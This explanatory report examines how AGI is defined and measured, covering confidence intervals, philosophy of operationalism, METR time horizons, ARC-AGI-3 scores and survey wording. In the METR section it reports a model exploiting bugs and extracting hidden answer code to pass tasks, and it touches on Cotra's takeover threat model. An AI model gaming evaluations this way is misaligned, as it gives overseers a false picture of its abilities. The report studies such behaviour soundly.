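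Many evaluators use a simpler formula, which puts the observed share p̂ in place of p under the square root. For 40 out of 50 it gives 69% to 91%, which is close to the Wilson interval. But for 50 out of 50 it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the system could never fail, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both on simulated results. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

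The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the ministry had taken all 200 from four employers, a system that suited one firm's way of filing documents would have succeeded at fifty similar tasks, and the interval would be too narrow. Taking one task from each employer largely avoids this.

A score needs an uncertainty interval for the sampling of tasks if it is used to generalise beyond the tasks tested. According to ExecutiveGov, a 2026 NIST publication separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A report that the system did 178 of these 200 tasks needs no such interval, but a claim about office work in general does. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

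A single attempt at each task also doesn't show whether the system would succeed at the same task tomorrow. Researchers at Princeton, who studied 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, argue that evaluators should therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy. They call their findings preliminary. A ministry with a larger budget could repeat some of the tasks on different days.

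### "Most", "virtually all" and "every"

Suppose the ministry runs the full test. The system completes all 20 tasks in each of seven kinds of work, 19 of 20 in each of two others, and none in the tenth, which is payroll. It completes 178 of the 200 tasks in total, or 89%, with an interval of 84% to 93%.

The adviser could describe this single set of results in several ways:

| The claim | How to read it | Result | True? |
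|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | More than half of the tasks | 178 of 200 | Yes |
| AI can do virtually all office work | At least 90% of the tasks | 89% | No |
| AI can do virtually all office work | Over 80% success in at least 90% of the kinds | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| AI can do every kind of office work | Over 80% success in all ten kinds | 9 of 10 | No |

Putting a number on "virtually all" isn't enough, because the result also depends on whether one counts tasks or kinds of work. If the adviser had meant "every" task, even the experienced employees would have failed, since the managers sent back a fifth of their work.

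The system's average of 89% meets the first condition of the ministry's criterion, although no firm could rely on the system to run its payroll. Its payroll results fail the second condition, which requires at least 10 successes in each kind of work.

Twenty tasks of each kind are too few to test whether a system succeeds more than 80% of the time in every kind. A score of 16 out of 20 gives an interval of 58% to 92%, and only a perfect score would put the whole interval above 80%. A system with a true success rate of 95% in every kind would have about one chance in 28,000 of getting a perfect score in all ten. A low minimum score in each kind will catch a complete failure without requiring thousands of tasks.

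The 89% also depends on the ministry's decision to test equal numbers of each kind. If payroll made up 30% of office work instead of 10%, the same system's average would be 69%, and it would fail. At 1% the average would be 98%.

### Why one-sentence definitions fail

Two papers from 2026 argue that claims about AGI leave such choices unstated. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) writes the claim that a system A is AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is the set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule, and B is the budget of computing power, time and tools. Saying only that "A is AGI" leaves all four unspecified.

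Majumdar then considers three popular one-sentence definitions. "Human-level intelligence" doesn't specify which humans, or what education or tools they have. "Able to solve any problem" includes problems that no program can solve, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If the speaker excludes those, the definition depends on the list of problems that remain. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with a theorem that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all conceivable worlds, so a good learner is good only at some range of tasks.

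These arguments show that the sentences are incomplete, not that a comparison with people is hopeless. The ministry's criterion is an example of how to complete such a sentence. Majumdar objects that humans vary, which is a reason to name the group used for comparison.

The paper's theorems support less than its conclusions suggest. One sound and useful theorem shows that if an opponent may choose any mix of tasks, the lowest average they can produce equals the system's score on its worst task, which in the ministry's test would be the zero for payroll. Majumdar also concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can overturn a claim of AGI, but the proof works only for changes larger than the share of failures that the definition tolerates. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, the proof requires moving more than 5% of the work to something the system can't do. Another theorem,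 that robustness to every disturbance is impossible, holds only for definitions that tolerate no failures.

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI. The claim rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly predict the behavior of every other program from its code. The theorem rules out a universal certifier, but a statistics office can still run one system on 200 tasks and report the result with a margin of error. Majumdar also calls AGI timelines "category errors", but that objection would not apply to a forecast that fills in the four blanks.

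Aguilera Briones's paper scores definitions of AGI on whether they can be failed, fix a broad range of tasks in advance, specify if the system must act on its own, name what the system is compared with, and keep the same meaning over time. None of the five families of definition scored high on all the requirements. The OpenAI charter's "most economically valuable work" only partly met each requirement, since it leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, and what cost and speed are required.

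An AI system can pass or fail a comparison with "a well-educated adult" depending on how the comparison is made. Someone who claims that AI outperforms such an adult on many tasks can choose the tasks. In a psychological test of the adult's whole range of abilities, a system must also match the adult's long-term memory, and the systems in the evidence from 2024 and 2025 did not.

The paper also recommends recording who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. The ministry's criterion doesn't mention appeals, and nothing in it stops a minister from changing the ten kinds of work after seeing the results.

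### What a measurement leaves out

The American physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept needs a method of measurement. His experiments reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what a figure for pressure meant when no instrument could measure it. In 1927 he proposed that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism.

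Bridgman's main example was length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). People measure a table with a ruler but the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. Bridgman thought these were strictly two concepts, and that scientists could use one name for both only because the two methods gave the same answer wherever both worked.

If Bridgman was right, "doing office work as well as people" would just mean passing the ministry's test. The usual objection is that nobody could then call the test bad. A payroll manager who complained that the system had passed but couldn't do the job would be contradicting a definition. Since her complaint makes sense, the phrase must mean more than passing the test. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that a separate concept for every method of measurement would leave science with endless concepts and no simple theory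 to connect them. Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

Bridgman's caution about stretching a measure still applies to AI. An evaluator who has measured success at one-hour tasks and wants to make claims about month-long projects is like someone who has measured length with rulers and now wants to use light beams. The evaluator should check that the old and new methods agree where they overlap. There also has to be a reason for the agreement. *Operationism again*, a commentary on Bridgman, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37, even though they measure different things.

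Psychologists call the missing quality construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. They developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues apply it to AI and distinguish several checks: whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, whether they resemble real conditions, whether the score predicts later performance, and whether it agrees with other tests of the same ability.

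The ministry's test does not fully cover the first two points. Each task stands alone, so the test does not measure whether the system remembers in March what a customer was promised in January. It also has no task that involves calming an angry colleague. The ministry could check the third point by tracking the firms that buy the system to see whether they manage with fewer staff.

Only about 53% of the benchmarks in the review came with any evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Most defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 48% of those definitions contested. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who independently read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published on their own.

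### Carnap's four requirements

If a criterion never captures the whole of a concept, its author needs another standard for judging it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered one in the 1940s and 1950s. He called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication" and listed four aims for it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses. It should also be exact and fruitful, which means useful for stating laws or connecting with established theories. If several candidates do equally well on these three aims, the simplest is best.

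These aims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* repeats Carnap's example of the whale, which people used to count as a fish. Biologists departed somewhat from everyday usage because a concept of fish that excluded whales was more useful to them. The ministry made a similar choice when it excluded greeting visitors. Greeting visitors is office work, but leaving it out lets the statistics office run the whole test on a computer.

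By Carnap's standards, the ministry's criterion is exact and fairly similar to the original sentence. Its fruitfulness will remain unproven until someone connects the scores to employment figures. It is not simple, and the ministry could have dropped some of its conditions if less money had been at stake. Carnap wanted only as much precision as the purpose requires, and he thought one concept could have several explications for different purposes, so the ministry and a company buying office software don't need to share a criterion.

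P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from imprecise language. Both points apply to AI policy. Ruth and Omar's quarrel over "AGI" disappeared once they stopped using the word. But if the ministry's system passes and its press release reads "AI now does office work as well as people", readers will assume this includes the receptionist's work. The ministry can avoid this by reporting what it measured, which is the share of sampled computer tasks that managers accepted.

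Aguilera Briones applies Carnap's requirements to AGI and adds that the author of a definition should be independent of the outcome. Carnap didn't need this requirement because biologists had nothing to gain from reclassifying whales, but an AI company may have a great deal to gain from a definition of AGI.

### When the test becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A benchmark score is an easily measured proxy for something people care about, and developers can raise the score without improving that thing.

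This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues describe how researchers trying to improve on a popular benchmark keep the techniques that happen to suit it. Over time, their methods fit the test better than the ability it is meant to measure. Test questions can also leak into the text that developers use to train a model. The review gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and they recommend hidden test sets and a steady supply of new questions.

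The ministry's criterion has some protection against gaming because the statistics office draws new tasks for each test. A developer who trains a system on thousands of real office tasks to pass has mostly made it better at office work, so this training is no reason to distrust the score. The score can mislead where the test differs from the job. The managers see only the finished document, so a developer could train the system to produce work that looks right to someone with ten minutes to mark it. Employers could also leave their hardest tasks off the lists because those tasks contain confidential information.

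The statistics office could check for the first problem by asking the firms that supplied the tasks to use a few of the results and report any errors they found later. If the managers had accepted work that turned out to be wrong, the score would be too high. The office could check for the second problem by auditing a few employers' lists.

### A checklist

| What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
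| The criterion has no purpose | Nobody can name a decision that would change if the system passed |
| "AI" could be any system | The verdict changes when someone swaps the product or adds a tool |
| The author chose convenient tasks | The score falls on tasks drawn by lottery from ordinary work |
| The comparator is missing | A trainee and an expert would lead to opposite verdicts |
| The sample is too small | The threshold lies inside the confidence interval |
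| An average hides a failure | One kind of work scores far below the total |
| Cost has no limit | The successful attempt cost more than hiring a person |
| Ability stands in for use, or use for ability | Someone cites a test score as proof of lost jobs, or sales as proof of skill |
| The judge has a stake | The company that gains from a pass picks or marks the tasks |
| There is no deadline | "Not yet" is an answer to every failure |
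| The test has low construct validity | The system passes, and people who do the job can name essential work it can't do |
| The test has become a target | Scores keep rising while results at work stay the same |

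## Published criteria for advanced AI and what they say of current systems

The imaginary ministry had to choose its own tasks, comparator and threshold. Researchers who have published criteria for advanced AI made these choices differently. Some compare a system with a percentile of people or add up its scores across several mental abilities. Others measure the length of the tasks a system can finish or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar game, or they name an event that would show that advanced AI had arrived. A model can therefore nearly meet one criterion while falling far short of another.

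### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early proposal in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They split the question "Is it AGI?" into how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. They rated narrow and general systems separately, classing the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. They found no competent general system in 2023, and suggested that "competent" general AI came closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

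The ratings gave people a way to describe ChatGPT, which was broad but mediocre. Toner thought this mixture had made the term "AGI" useless. But the paper only described what a suitable benchmark would contain and left others to build it, so anyone who wants to assign a level to GPT-6 Astra has to choose the tasks first.

The comparison with "skilled adults" also sets a higher standard than it may seem to, because it refers to people who have the skill in question. For translating Polish into Welsh, the comparison group is people who know both languages. A system that was competent at most cognitive tasks would therefore be more versatile than any human being, since nobody has the combined skills of an average translator, tax lawyer, radiologist and programmer.

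The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* similarly criticizes definitions, such as Hassabis's, that require AGI to do anything any human can do. It argues that they sound like a human-level milestone but set a standard almost no human meets, which makes AGI seem further away than it is. It proposes "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that reasons as well as an average person but might lack abilities such as long-term memory. One reader objected that a definition most humans satisfy is useless, because people's worries about AGI concerned things few humans can do. Another reader suggested comparing AI with a median person who has had a month's training in the task, since most people don't know the rules of chess but could learn them.

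New labels like these can quickly take on conflicting meanings. "Strong AGI" here means systems as good as the average person, but in the joint essay by the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, it means systems at least as good as the best people.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. They divided these abilities into ten areas worth 10 points each, and only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

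| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Three areas did not improve, including memory storage and memory retrieval. Memory storage means learning something new, such as a story or a user's correction, and still knowing it later. Memory retrieval includes not making things up.

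Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score, which is easy to misread. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero for memory storage would score 90%, even though it would remember nothing it had learned the day before. The ministry's test had the same problem, with an average of 89% despite a complete failure at payroll.

The total also depends on weighting the areas equally, a choice meant to give priority to breadth. If memory storage counted for half the score and the other nine areas shared the rest, GPT-5 would get about 32%. Without memory storage, it would get 63%. GPT-5 would fall short of AGI under any weights, because the definition requires full marks in every area, but the weights affect how close it seems.

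The paper tests narrow abilities one by one so that a system can't hide a missing ability with a workaround, such as software that saves notes for a model and feeds them back the next day. That makes sense if the goal is to learn whether a machine's mind resembles a person's, but an employer may not care whether the system remembers a customer or looks her up, as long as it gets her order right.

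The definition leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how of particular jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score does not directly predict automation. They specify tasks and give examples rather than publishing a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder for developers to game, but two assessors could reach different totals for the same model. The 57% score is also more than a year old, so it does not show how GPT-6 Astra would perform.

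### Giving the expert a time limit

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at tasks such as sitting exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at projects such as founding a company or writing a large piece of software.

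Ngo's definition works like Chalmers's subscript gambit, except that the subscripts form a scale. Two people who disagree about whether a model is AGI can each state the value of t they have in mind, and may find that one means a minute and the other a year. But the definition still uses the vague word "most" twice, and Ngo did not supply a test.

METR's time horizon resembles a measured version of Ngo's definition, but the two use time differently. Ngo's t is how long the human expert gets to work on an assignment. A historian can write a passable essay on the French Revolution in an hour and a much better one in a month, so the AI has to beat stronger work on the same assignment as t increases. METR sets one standard of success for each task and measures how long a person takes to reach it.

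### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has four steps:

1. METR hires people to do each task as fast as they can. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
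2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software marks the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, and one way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half whatever the value of b. For a model with a horizon of eight hours and a b of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at two-hour tasks, 50% at eight-hour tasks and 20% at 32-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

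A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can run on its own. Models that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, including those at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

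METR's figures depend on some debatable choices, such as ignoring people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all the models alike barely changes the rate of growth.

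When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs and broke task rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these cheating attempts.

Equal steps on METR's chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose nearly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR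 assumes. This makes the recent part of the trend more reliable than the early part, at least up to the longest tasks in the data.

### The November 2026 figures

By spring 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new set with much longer tasks. They found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

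If that trend continues, the horizon would reach 40 hours in late January 2027, about two months after the results were published on 20 November. Going from 27 to 40 hours takes log₂(40/27), or about 0.57, of a doubling, and each doubling takes 3.6 months. Another year at the same rate would multiply the horizon by ten.

The rate of growth is more certain than the date when models reach the 40-hour mark. If the new figures were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true horizon in November could have been as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. At 62 hours, models would already have passed the 40-hour mark, but at 12 they would be more than six months away from it. An error of this size is possible because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

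### Why 40 hours is not a week's job

Faisal's headline shows how people will probably interpret a 40-hour horizon. It was also premature, since 27 hours is less than three and a half working days. But even a 40-hour horizon would not mean that a model could do what an office worker does in a working week.

A 50% success rate is low for an employee. If the curve had the same slope as in the example above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of ten hours or less.

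Most jobs also consist of many short tasks rather than a single long one. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A reliable model with a fairly short horizon could replace an employee whose week consists of 20 two-hour tasks. But a model that succeeded on 95% of those tasks would complete all 20 in only about 36% of weeks, if its failures were independent.

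METR gives three reasons why a long time horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs. First, its human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours and someone who knew the project could do faster. Second, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Third, a computer can mark the tasks, whereas real work often involves other people and has no definite right answer.

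The new tests included some work that calls for judgement, and models did worse on it. METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the best models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

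Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. According to Hong (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. At OpenAI, when agents succeeded at tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once more than half the time (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). METR's tests do not allow such help.

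Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Faisal gives his 80% horizons for real tasks as about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. These ratios are rough because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure and inferred the METR-style horizons from other benchmarks. If real-world horizons were also doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put them about 18 months behind. Naam finds the gap is widening, in which case the delay is growing too.

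A planner can use the time horizon to see how fast AI is improving at tasks that a computer can grade. She would still need something like the ministry's test to predict what will happen to a particular office.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's definition of AGI concerns how much practice a system needs before it can do something new, which the time horizon doesn't show. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with 135 game-like environments that come without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, work out the aim and then achieve it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* tested 458 people and found that humans could solve every environment. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a system has to learn efficiently as well as finish.

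When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 had raised the best score to 7.78%, and Claude Opus 5 had then raised it to 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, both with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Cheaper models remained far behind. In October, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, though it scored 89% on the original ARC-AGI test.

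GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 70.3% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up keeps only the notes a model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The choice of set-up affected the first Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Depending on the reasoning setting, that model scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

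There are good arguments for both set-ups. The standard one gives every model the same conditions, so people can compare companies' systems fairly, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the human players could remember things they hadn't written down, so the adapted set-up is arguably closer to the conditions they had. The choice also changes which model is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On their best listed scores, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. ARC Prize now reports results from both set-ups and labels them.

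ARC Prize, which made the benchmark, had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Astra used 51.7% fewer per level on average, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it had surpassed human parity by this measure.

In April, ARC Prize had presented its human results by saying "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It still did not call Astra AGI after the model's success, consistent with its statement at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark tests one ability that an AGI would need, so a low score can rule out AGI but a high score cannot establish it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that the real world is more complex and open-ended. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, thinks the "general" in AGI probably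 means that no single test will ever be enough.

### Criteria stated as events

Someone interested mainly in consequences can describe an event instead of abilities. Fully automated AI research is a common choice because it might speed up all later progress, but forecasters don't all define it the same way.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly at the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Cotra's test for full automation is whether firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%.

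The Superhuman AI Researcher test compares AI working alone with people working alone, while Cotra's test compares it with people and AI working together. Suppose a company's scientists make one unit of progress a month on their own, its AI makes two on its own, and together they make four. The company would choose the AI over the scientists, so it has a Superhuman AI Researcher. But firing the scientists would halve its progress, so it fails Cotra's test. An adviser who heard both forecasts described as "automated AI research" could expect the company to do without its scientists well before it was ready to.

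Lifland and colleagues expect their milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down, so by their account it has not happened yet. Help Net Security's description of OpenAI supports this. Between January and August 2026, agents there did more and more of the coding and experiments but rarely did the high-level planning.

Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, is much more demanding. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems, along with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, manufacture chips and find substitutes when materials ran out. Cotra thinks today's AI clearly could not do this.

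AI could be capable of all this and still not meet her test. If people still built and maintained the power stations themselves, the AI might not have enough robots to keep the electricity on after those people died. Cotra's milestone therefore depends on deployment as well as ability, which she regards as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Her definition exposes her disagreement with anyone who expects a much longer delay, which a definition based on ability alone would hide.

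The other reason is that Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world. The milestone is closely connected to that danger because an AI system that killed everybody before it could maintain its own power supply would also destroy itself. It would be a poor warning sign, however. Cotra acknowledges that AI could take control while still depending on people for physical work, and says that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. She also expects a period when people and robots work side by side and nobody can tell whether the remaining people are still needed.

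No one can test self-sufficiency directly, so observers have to look for partial evidence, such as the number of chip factories that run without staff.

### One model against many tests

After Huang and Brockman suggested that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society compared the model's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game to recent benchmarks. Some of the tests were designed for robots and driverless cars. The evidence is uneven, as a few examples show.

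| Test | What a system has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Hold a conversation as a person would | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain by its design | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% on the standard set-up, 99.9% on the adapted one |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 57.2% |
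| Coffee test | Enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee | Can't attempt it without a robot |

Astra beat the human baseline in one row, scored just over half marks in another, and cannot pass the coffee test, which Scientific American says is often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The first two rows rely on results from Astra's predecessors. Applying them to Astra may be reasonable, since newer models usually keep their predecessors' abilities, but they aren't tests of Astra itself. AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated the model on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

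Some older proposals would be hard to apply to any model. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, which requires a machine to be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work, in which even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for an employee. But Epoch AI is one small employer with unusual work, and the result might have been different at an accounting firm.

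Which model is most advanced depends on the skill being measured. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it came out and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the reverse order for software engineering, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. A mathematician and a programmer who both say the best model is nearly AGI could therefore mean different models.

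People can also credit a model with another system's work. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society therefore treats the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, not as something Astra has shown it can do.

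Most of the listed tests also have no agreed pass mark, so people can call 57.2% either impressive or inadequate. The ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed are an exception, because the two men said in advance that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

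## Wording surveys, forecasts and bets

Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can shift by decades depending on how the milestone is described. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. A random group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 estimated when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Both groups were told to ignore work such as jury service,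 where being human is itself an advantage, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

In all three surveys, researchers gave a much later date for "every occupation" than for "every task". The occupation date should be no later than the task date, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task could also do every job.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
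|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but it may be the order of the questions. Before respondents estimated when all occupations would be automated, they did the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a difficult case may lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

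AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that researchers gave confused answers about when machines could replace human workers. The median researcher expected an even chance of machines doing every task within 40 years and every occupation within 90, but a job expected to be among the last automated had a median of 100 years. The medians could only fall in this order if some respondents gave an earlier date for all jobs than for that one job, which is contradictory.

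Another possible explanation is that only the tasks group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers in the occupations group who feared a great war might therefore have given later dates. But this fear would have to be extreme to explain the gap. In 2016, when AI Impacts asked for the probability of each milestone within 20 years, the median answers were 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations. If the milestones are equivalent, disruption alone could explain that difference only if researchers thought science had about a one in a thousand chance of continuing normally for 20 years.

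The wording probably contributes too. "Task" suggests something short and well specified, while "occupation" brings to mind physical skill, difficult customers and responsibility for mistakes. The survey calls its occupations milestone "full automation of labor", which suggests workers losing their jobs, so some respondents may have estimated when workers would be replaced, despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

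The surveys can't separate these explanations because the wording, the job questions and the assumption about science always changed together. AI Impacts could separate the explanations by changing one of these features at a time, for example by asking some people the occupations question without the job questions before it. It could also find out what people picture when they read "task". According to its *FAQ* on methods, AI Impacts already tests questions by having volunteers say aloud what they think each one means.

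Even with a single definition, forecasts changed with the form of the question. In 2023, researchers who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the same 50% point 34 years away. Researchers also seemed unaware of how much they disagreed. In 2016, more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date, although the predictions varied widely.

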